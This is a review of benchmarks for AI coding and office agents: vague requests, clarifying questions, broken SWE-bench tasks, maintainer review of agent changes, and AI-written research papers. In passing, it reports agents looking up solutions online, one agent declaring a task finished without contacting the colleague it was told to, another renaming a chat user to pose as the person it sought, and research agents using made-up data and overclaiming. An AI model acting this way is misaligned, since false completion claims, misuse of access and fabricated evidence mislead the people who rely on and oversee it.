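How often agents ask for clarification and how often they succeed depend on the harness as well as the model. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked for clarification in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Moving from another harness, OpenClaw, to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

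OpenAI found an effect in the same direction outside programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. The requests are precise and complete, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. When the researchers shortened the prompts to give less context, the model performed worse. They also concede that working out what a task involves often takes effort in real life, and that the main GDPval scores don't reflect this effort.

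### SWE-bench issues with a chance to ask

AM-Bench only estimates how much answers would help. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a second model supplies them. GPT-4o first wrote a shorter version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but dropping much of the detail. Agents then worked with the full issue, with the short version alone, or with the short version and a simulated user who had read the full issue. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, could reveal only what was in the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing. If the agent asked for anything else, the simulated user replied that it did not have the information.

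All six models resolved significantly more issues when they had to ask questions than when they worked from the short version alone. The largest relative improvement was 74%, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 35%. When it asked questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full issues. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These ratios are more useful than the absolute rates, which the paper reports inconsistently. One table implies that Sonnet 4 resolved about 62% of issues when it asked questions, but the text gives 41.8%.

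Asking questions recovered much of the loss, but never all of it. The instructions in this condition required agents to ask, however. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full or a short issue and let them decide whether to ask. An ideal agent would ask about every short issue and no full one.

| Model | Mild prompt: asked about short / full issues | Strong prompt: asked about short / full issues |
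|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The mild prompt told agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, and the strong prompt told them that asking questions was critical to success. Only Sonnet 4 came close to the ideal. Under the strong prompt, Llama asked about almost everything, whether or not anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all, although its coding ability was comparable to Sonnet 4's.

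The models also differed in what they asked. The two Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking about the behaviour the user wanted, and needed about four questions per issue. Qwen asked six when forced to ask, including some that the repository could have answered. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that a user would not know. Such questions are like asking the product manager in the account-deletion example how the settings page confirms an email change.

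More capable models have less need to ask which files to change. Sonnet 3.5 resolved 60% of issues when it had asked and 38% when it hadn't, compared with 67% and 61% for Sonnet 4. The models chose when to ask, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that more capable agents can find information that weaker ones need to be given.

Agents that search for unstated requirements still miss many of them, especially the constraints on a change and how to check the result. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measures how much of the information needed before coding appears in an agent's record of its work. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and checking the result. For OpenAI's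 Codex, the figures were 65.6%, 49.0% and 37.1%.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that SWE-bench issues people had marked as underspecified contained more code snippets, error messages and instructions for reproducing the problem than the shortened issues did. The shortened issues may therefore exaggerate how much real users leave out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives researchers more control over what is omitted. GPT-5 labels the kinds of information in each of the 500 issues and rewrites the issue three times, dropping a different random selection of kinds each time.

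Newer models have surpassed the absolute success rates in *Ambig-SWE*, whose newest models date from 2025. By February 2026 the best score on the full issues was 80.9%. There is less evidence that the paper's finding about questions is outdated. The models in AM-Bench came out about a year later, and in three of the four harnesses they asked questions in only about one in ten underspecified runs.

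### Requests written to sound like a colleague

Other benchmarks start from a vague request and have no complete version to compare it with. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) presents 205 scenarios in which an agent operates a simulated iPhone. In one, the user asks it to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can share a podcast, with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods does what the user literally asked, but the phone is playing in stereo with the balance pushed to one side, so each listener would hear only part of the sound, at different volumes. To pass, the agent must also switch to mono, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing.

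Agents cannot ask questions in this benchmark, so they must be able to find everything they need by inspecting the phone. Two experts checked whether each scenario made this possible and whether ordinary users would share its unstated expectation. An agent passes only if it meets every criterion.

| Model | All scenarios | Unstated goals | Irreversible harm | Privacy and security | Accessibility |
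|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 45.7% | 35.7% | 30.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 24.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 15.7% | 30.4% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

The other ten models scored between 4.9% and 30.2%. Even GPT-5.2-pro failed more than half the scenarios, although it met 72.7% of the individual criteria on average. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that had met only some of the criteria. They found that agents often acted without looking around first, switched on a feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

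These scores are low partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one passed. The 48.3% score therefore doesn't measure how often agents misread everyday requests. Some failures may also come from trouble operating the phone, which can't be ruled out because no version of the scenarios spells out the requirements. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2-pro, so 48.3% may no longer be the best score an agent could get.

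*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) applies a similar idea to office and software work. It turns a real code change, a known security flaw or a business scenario into a short, colloquial request, written in the voice of someone who might have made it. In the programming tasks, this may be a developer, an algorithm engineer, a product manager, a tester or someone from operations. The request leaves out the cause of the problem and the solution, and often also the file to change, the exact data format, how to handle unusual cases and how far the change should extend. Of the 80 programming tasks, 34 come from real commits, and the rest are reimplementations or invented projects.

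This style of request is partly meant to stop agents from finding the original discussion by searching the web for its wording. The makers say they also want to test whether an agent can recover the missing details from the workspace and settle the rest with a reasonable assumption. Before admitting a task, they confirm that the untouched workspace scores no more than 0.3 and that a reference solution gets full marks. This shows that the task has a solution, but not that someone who had seen only the request could have worked out the grading criteria.

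### Requirements that benchmark makers omit by accident

Benchmarks meant to be complete also omit requirements. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the issue was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or more on either scale excluded the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, 68.3% of tasks failed the screening.

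OpenAI acknowledged that its task selection was probably too strict. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the selected tasks. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so flaws in the original benchmark must have caused some of the earlier failures.

Even this filter let many faulty tasks through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint require a function called "get_annotation". The issue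 never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue never mentioned. A SymPy contributor had fixed three separate problems with one function in a single pull request, but the benchmark task described only one of them. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the tests for the other two. A colleague of the contributor could have seen all three reports or asked how much the change should cover.

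A model can also get past such omissions by remembering the project's later history. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" in Django, a framework for building websites. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version. Such recall would not help with a company's private code or with a decision that nobody has made yet.

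OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a separate team of engineers put the share at 34.1%. The automated reviewers could read the repository, which helped them distinguish gaps that a solver could fill by searching nearby code from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer without asking.

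By then, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If more than a quarter of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones. Some have tests so loose that incomplete work can pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing requirement. This is a minor problem for comparing models but a bigger one for judging how they cope with missing context, because a lucky guess looks the same as good judgement.

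Automatic screening is unlikely to remove the problem soon. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) uses a language model to filter out unclear issues and compares its judgments with those of OpenAI's annotators. The chosen filter was right for 83% of the issues it flagged, but it caught only about a tenth of those the annotators had called underspecified. Its makers chose it because they wanted to discard few good tasks, even if that meant keeping many unclear ones.

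Benchmarks with similar names also differ in how much help they give the agent. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compares 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test adding features. FEA-Bench gives the agent the names, inputs and descriptions of the functions it should write, FeatureBench leaves the function outlines in place for most tasks, and FeatBench gives no such hints.

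Shayanfar and colleagues also found that successful changes by Claude Opus 4.6 were larger than the original human changes on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. Missing hints could explain this, since an agent that doesn't know how far a change should extend may do more than necessary. However, the benchmarks also select different kinds of change. FeatBench includes only modifications to existing functions, while FeatureBench removes at least 100 lines of working code for the agent to restore. Either way, a solution can pass FeatBench despite containing a good deal of unrequested code, which a maintainer might object to under a project's unwritten standards.

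OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the source of the tasks. Issues and pull requests are parts of a conversation between contributors and maintainers, but a benchmark uses one message without the rest. An issue that omits a function's name is a defective test question, even though it was a good way to start a discussion within the project.

### Whether vague requests only measure guessing

If an agent cannot ask questions and the grader accepts only one answer that the agent has no way to find, the score measures guessing. The Pylint task is a clear example. Some AM-Bench results also look like guesswork. On the underspecified versions of the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.9% of the time, but in all three only 11.0% of the time. Guessing may not explain the whole difference, since agents can be erratic on complete requests too.

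Guessing well is useful at work, and experienced employees can often guess what a vague request means because they know what the requester usually wants. But a benchmark that rewards good guesses should supply enough material for a sensible person to reach the answer, as *Implicit Intelligence* tries to do. Otherwise it mostly rewards agents that happen to share the task author's habits.

One remedy is to accept more than one outcome. The graders in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* check whether a result meets the intended requirements rather than comparing it with a single reference solution. In GDPval, experts see unlabelled pieces of work and choose the better one, so two quite different reports can both do well. This makes grading less certain, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

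Accepting several outcomes works for the text on a button, but not for the invoices, because the company wants one particular outcome and a grader that accepted either outcome would reward an agent for not asking. In that case, it is better to let the agent ask and to grade its questions.

In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a coding agent builds new software for a client and can question a second agent that has the complete requirements. A third agent checks that each reply is accurate and reveals no more than the question called for. Separate scores measure how well the coding agent has understood the requirements and whether the finished software passes its acceptance tests, so the results distinguish an agent that asks well but programs badly from one that does the reverse.

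A grader must also penalise needless questions, or an agent could do well by asking about everything, as Llama did. *CONTRA* (2026) allows five questions per task and scores them with F1, a measure that falls when an agent misses a necessary question or asks an unnecessary one. It reports that agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, an older method that generates several programs and asks about the points where they behave differently, produces many unnecessary questions.

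Scores for asking clarifying questions depend on which questions someone decided in advance were necessary, and on what the agent has been told. *ClarEval* (2026) instructs the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous and not to guess. A good score therefore shows that an agent can ask useful questions when prompted, which is easier than noticing unprompted that something is missing. The replies to the agent's questions come from a fixed script, so every agent gets the same treatment.

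Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one. It has access to the full issue and always replies at once. The product manager in the earlier example might take two days to answer, or might not have thought about the invoices until the agent asked.

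## Project standards that automatic tests do not check

A maintainer may refuse an agent's change even if the code does what the requester wanted and passes every hidden test. The tests only run the code, while the maintainer also reads it and will have to maintain it. The maintainer may object that the change lacks documentation or its own tests, ignores the project's style, or is needlessly complicated. The maintainer may also find that it breaks another part of the software or fails in a case that nobody thought to test.

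Only some of these objections concern context. Damage and overlooked faults are ordinary errors, which better tests could catch. Standards for style, documentation and complexity depend on the project, and may be written in a contributor guide, visible in the neighbouring code, or known only to the people who review changes.

### A working function that was not ready to merge

An issue in stdlib, a very large JavaScript library, is a request for a function that extracts part of a text by counting grapheme clusters, the units that readers see as single characters. A family emoji counts as one, although the computer stores it as several joined symbols. The issue gives the function's name and three arguments, and links to a related module. The human who wrote the real version also wrote 26 test cases, including some for emoji with skin tones and positions counted from the end of the text.

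Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a working version. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), a reviewer compared it with the human's code and found that it was longer and did not use the library's existing function for counting clusters. It also checked the types of its arguments unnecessarily and included a branch that can never run. That branch handles a count of zero, but the code gets the count by adding one to a number that is never negative.

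None of this affects the result for valid input, but duplicated code means maintainers have to make the same update in two places whenever the rules for counting clusters change. The agent's change also lacked adequate tests and documentation and had formatting or typing problems. The reviewer estimated that it would take 15 minutes to make the change ready to merge.

### METR's comparison of tests and human review

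That function was one of 18 tasks METR took from two mature open-source projects, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing library. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the tasks in a basic agent program, and METR discarded runs in which the model found the human solution online.

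The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. This is close to the 44% chance of success that the formula gives on a 1.3-hour task for an agent with a one-hour time horizon and a β of 0.6.

METR's researchers reviewed one change for each of 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged as submitted, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
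|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Linting is an automatic check for style and common mistakes. Each of the 15 changes had at least three of these problems. The reviewers estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the changes that had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original developers needed for the whole job.

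The standards the agent missed were public. METR read all 18 issues and concluded that none required inside knowledge, since these projects hold their discussions in public and document their code well. The agent had instructions to run any linting steps it found, yet about three quarters of its changes had linting, formatting or typing problems. The instructions did not mention the project's documentation, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the defects.

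The reviewers were outsiders to both projects and knew that an AI had written the code. METR calls their repair estimates very rough. Finding no mergeable changes in a sample of 15 also doesn't show that the agent never produces one. If 15% of its changes were mergeable, a sample of that size would contain none about one time in eleven. Many projects have lower standards than these two, and current models are much stronger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

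### Maintainers review changes without knowing who wrote them

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The changes came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

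The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their repositories restored to the state before each fix. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, giving a main reason when they asked for revisions. METR mixed in 47 of the original human changes and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written any change.

Concealing the author matters because reviewers treat AI-written code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 85.4% of respondents were willing to accept a human's documentation update without further explanation once it had passed the automatic checks, but only 66.9% were willing to accept an AI-written one. For code clean-ups, the figures were 86.2% for human-written changes and 73.6% for AI-written ones.

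METR's maintainers may still have guessed which code was AI-written, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a human fix that the project merged years ago. Maintainers also saw different solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that they became harsher or more lenient as they reviewed more of them.

Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files and told maintainers to ignore missing tests, a defect found in all four of the changes that passed the tests in 2025. The human fixes were also small, averaging about 17 changed lines, while those in the earlier comparison averaged more than 500. On the other hand, the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automatic checks and had to rely on METR's statement that the changes had passed a set of tests.

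METR counted any change that failed the hidden tests as one the maintainers would reject. OpenAI's audits of the benchmark showed that correct solutions can fail the tests, so METR had maintainers review 31 of the failed changes. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of them.

### Correcting for reviewers who disagree

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had merged all of them. But on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many refusals must have been over small matters that another reviewer, or the same one on another day, might have decided differently.

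METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's attempts, the corrected rate is 34 / 0.68 = 50%, meaning that they approve the model's changes half as often as human changes under the same review. The test scores need no correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

Averaged over the five models, the gap between the test score and the approval rate is 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. These two figures are enough to recover the averages behind them. If A is the share of attempts that passed the tests and M is the share that maintainers approved, then

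A − M = 34.9
A − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives M × (1 / 0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and A about 57.6.

| Average over the five models | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the hidden tests | 57.6% |
| Approved by maintainers | 22.7% |
| Approved, after correction | 33.4% |

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after the correction. By these averages, that share is about 60% before the correction and 40% after it.

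The correction assumes that maintainers approve 68% of mergeable changes and none of the others. If they also approve one in ten of the changes they should refuse, about 51% of the test-passing changes are mergeable, not the 58% given by simple division. The correction could instead be too small, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and approved them more readily, which would make the 68% too high.

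The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. A standard 95% confidence interval for a sample of that size runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 points, still a substantial gap, and 30 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

METR also reports the gap for each project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there may reflect a stricter reviewer rather than stricter project standards.

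### Horizons under maintainer review

METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, using the annotators' time estimates for SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

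Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about 50 minutes if a change only has to pass the tests, and about 8 minutes if a maintainer has to approve it. METR considers the large gap between these two kinds of horizon its most reliable finding about horizons.

The individual values are much less reliable. The annotators' estimates fall into a few broad bands, and the shortest band counts as 4 minutes, so a 2-minute horizon is an extrapolation to tasks shorter than any in the data. The fit also appears to use the maintainers' uncorrected decisions, which would make the second column too low. None of these horizons is comparable with those from METR's own task suite.

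It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing. Corrected approval rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5), a difference significant only at the 10% level. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, approval rates rose faster than test scores. The data are consistent with either a widening or a constant gap, and the newest model they cover is from September 2025.

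### Which refusals come from missing context

METR sorted the maintainers' rejections by main reason. Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, including changes that were too long or ignored the repository's standards, and others because they broke something else or did not properly fix the reported problem. Many more changes passed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with its predecessor, but maintainers also found more that passed without working correctly. The approval rate hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, because many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected for code quality alone. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

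The functional errors are a weakness of the tests and of the agents' programming. The 24-point gap therefore overstates the effect of unwritten standards.

Functional errors are not always easy to distinguish from violations of unstated requirements. In another stdlib task from the 2025 comparison, the agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returns the list and skips empty positions, whereas the human's version returns nothing and does not skip them. The tests check neither behaviour, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the issue which was right. A stdlib maintainer would probably know, in which case the apparent functional error is a failure to meet an unstated requirement.

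METR raises two further objections to reading its results as a limit on what agents can do. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work, while the agents had a single attempt. The original human changes had already been through this process, so the comparison sets first drafts against finished work. Many of the agents' changes might have been acceptable after one round of comments, at some cost to the maintainer who writes them. (The time that developers spend cleaning up AI-written code enters into METR's productivity trials.)

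The other objection is that a better prompt could state the standards. A benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, comes closer to testing this. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for their own repositories. Each prompt includes the project's rules for tests, linting and style. A solution scores zero if it has a blocker, which is a fault that would stop the maintainer from merging the change. Otherwise it gets a weighted score for the grading criteria it meets.

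Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at the launch in June 2026, with 51.8% on the whole set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Because each set contains the next, these figures imply average scores of about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. The headline figure of 13.4% is therefore low largely because it covers only the hardest tasks. Lu and colleagues did not run the tasks without the written rules, so their results do not show how much the rules helped.

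One example shows what a list of rules can miss. The task is to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function called LOG_WARNING. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same today, but if a developer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code is merged.

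The written style rules do not cover this point, and no project could write down every such case in advance. But a careful C++ programmer who had never seen the project could have foreseen the problem, so the agent seems to have lacked judgement rather than insider knowledge.

### Evidence from newer models and real pull requests

No published study appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026. The nearest substitute is the later results on FrontierCode, although language models do part of the grading and no maintainer reviews the individual results. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a leaderboard that draws on Cognition's data, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 54.6% on the 100 hardest tasks as of 5 October 2026. Four months earlier, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the original version. The two scores are not strictly comparable because the revised benchmark gives zero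 to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. But that rule can only lower a score, so models have probably improved a good deal at meeting maintainers' criteria.

Much of the research on real pull requests covers older agents. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines attempts to make software faster and finds that projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests from the first half of 2025 and 80% of the humans'. Most of this gap reflects who did the merging rather than the quality of the work. Human contributors often have permission to merge their own pull requests, an advantage agents almost never have. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans'.

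The same research shows that approval is an imperfect standard. The researchers measured how 30 merged fixes by agents affected the software's speed. Of these, 18 delivered the intended improvement, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. FrontierCode checks for this fault by running the agent's new tests on the original code and requiring them to fail.

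Coding agents often write weak tests. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files from pull requests by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak or no explicit checks of the result. A maintainer who sees that a pull request includes tests may give it more credit than it deserves. METR's 2026 study deliberately did not count weak tests as a defect, and might have found an even larger gap if it had.

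Needless code may be less widespread. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) counts 2,717 unnecessary pieces of code in 6,724 agent-written changes that solved their tasks, or about two for every five changes. In a simulation of automatic removal, the best rule found 70% of the unnecessary pieces, but more than four in ten of the pieces it removed were needed, so a reviewer who understands the code still has to decide what to remove.

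### Research that the original authors rejected

The standards for a good research paper are even harder to turn into tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model no longer resemble its training data.

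Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days with $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 of their peers, nine of whom expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the only technical fault a person had to fix was a bug in the agent program.

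An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6 and the one on data got 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers criticised the agent for using hand-picked or made-up data and for drawing conclusions that went well beyond the evidence. In the second case, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and argued that no such signal would.

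The agents did not seem to lack background knowledge, since both reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own. The agents also had more guidance than METR's agents, because they could consult AI reviewers throughout. The AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. In response, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but did not redesign the experiments.

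This makes it less likely that a chance to revise would close the gap, at least for research. It is weaker evidence about code, where a maintainer may only ask for a missing page of documentation. The AI reviewers also listed serious and trivial faults together, and a human reviewer might have made it clearer which ones mattered.

The agents also failed to meet some standards that were stated explicitly. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and both agents spent less time exploring ideas than they had been told to. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of such instructions over several days of work.

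A repeat of the second experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent improved on the earlier run by finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no new contribution. This run also included experiments too small to support a conclusion.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months working on the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI would soon automate its own development. They avoided ordinary conference review partly because it is so noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline where such noise matters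 most. But the experiment had no human comparison like METR's 47 human changes, so it is unclear how the same reviewers would have graded a capable researcher who had only six days.

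## Colleagues, linked tasks and changing surroundings

A reviewer usually sees work when it is nearly finished, but in most jobs other people affect the work from the start. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to order laptops for next month's new employees. A benchmark version would supply a list of the employees, a price list and a budget, and a program would check the completed order form.

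In a real office, no single person has all that information. The recruiter knows who has accepted an offer, each team leader knows what kind of machine a new hire needs, and the finance director must approve any order above a certain amount. The agent can't find the approval by searching files, because it doesn't exist until the director gives it.

The order is also linked to other tasks. The number of laptops depends on last month's hiring decisions, the IT department will use the order to plan the set-up, and the accounts department will match the invoice against it. If the agent leaves out a project code, the mistake may go unnoticed until it holds up the payment six weeks later.

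The situation also changes during the job. While the agent waits for the finance director to approve the order, one recruit withdraws and the supplier raises its prices. By the time the approval arrives, the agent should no longer place that order.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes real work in similar terms and adds that people may disagree afterwards about how well someone did a job. He expects these complications to matter more as agents move from tasks that take hours to ones that take weeks or months.

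### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) sets its tasks in a fictional software start-up with its own websites for code, files, project management and chat. The agent's colleagues on the chat service are language models, each with a name, job, responsibilities and projects. The benchmark has 175 tasks from software engineering, project management, human resources, finance and other office work, and 41 of them involve these colleagues. The researchers aimed to make the instructions clear enough that a human worker would not have to go back to the requester, but might have to ask a co-worker.

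In one task, the agent fills in part of a US tax form for a research credit. It finds most of the figures in the company's records, but has to ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. The agent gets five points for answering all 16 questions on the form correctly and three points for contacting Wong. The score for a task is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

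where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 if it does not. An agent that guessed the two ambiguous answers correctly without contacting Wong would score 0.5 × 5/8, or about 0.31, while one that also asked him would score 1.

Another task shows how steps within a job depend on one another. The agent has to move unfinished issues to the next work period, notify the people responsible, measure how much of the code the tests cover, write a report, and revise it after comments from a project manager. In the example run, it did the first two steps but could not get the coverage program to work. It then failed to produce the report, so the manager had nothing to comment on. It earned four of the eight points and scored 0.25.

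*Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the first results, completing 24% of tasks and scoring about 34% with partial credit. In a later version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% and scored 39.3%. Under the formula, these two figures mean that Gemini earned an average of about 48% of the available points per task. It earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it did not complete, so it was usually a long way from finishing them.

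Later scores are harder to find. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a page that collects results from elsewhere, lists 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Several of its entries for older models match the partial-credit scores in the paper, so the two newer scores are probably partial-credit too. If DeepSeek's model also earned a quarter of the points on tasks it failed, it completed about 45% of all the tasks. Both models date from 2025, and the figures are second-hand, so they are weak evidence of what the best current agents would score.

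Some failures involved colleagues. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent declared the task finished without contacting her. Another agent could not find the person it needed on the chat service, so it renamed another user to that person's name.

Agents did badly on tasks that required the chat service, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as a lack of communication skills. But those tasks often required other things that the agents were bad at, such as operating complicated websites. One agent repeatedly got stuck because it could not click the button to close a welcome message. Xu and colleagues did not have people attempt the tasks, so it is unclear how often a competent newcomer would have failed to get what they needed from the same coworkers.

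### Simulated partners and real people

Simulated colleagues, like the simulated users who answer an agent's questions about a vague request, may be more helpful than real ones. If so, a benchmark that relies on them would overstate how well an agent would do in an office. Xu et al. examined runs of all 41 tasks involving simulated colleagues in an early version of the benchmark and found only one problem, which came from an ambiguous role description. This suggests that the models playing the colleagues kept to their roles, but it isn't evidence that they behaved like real people.

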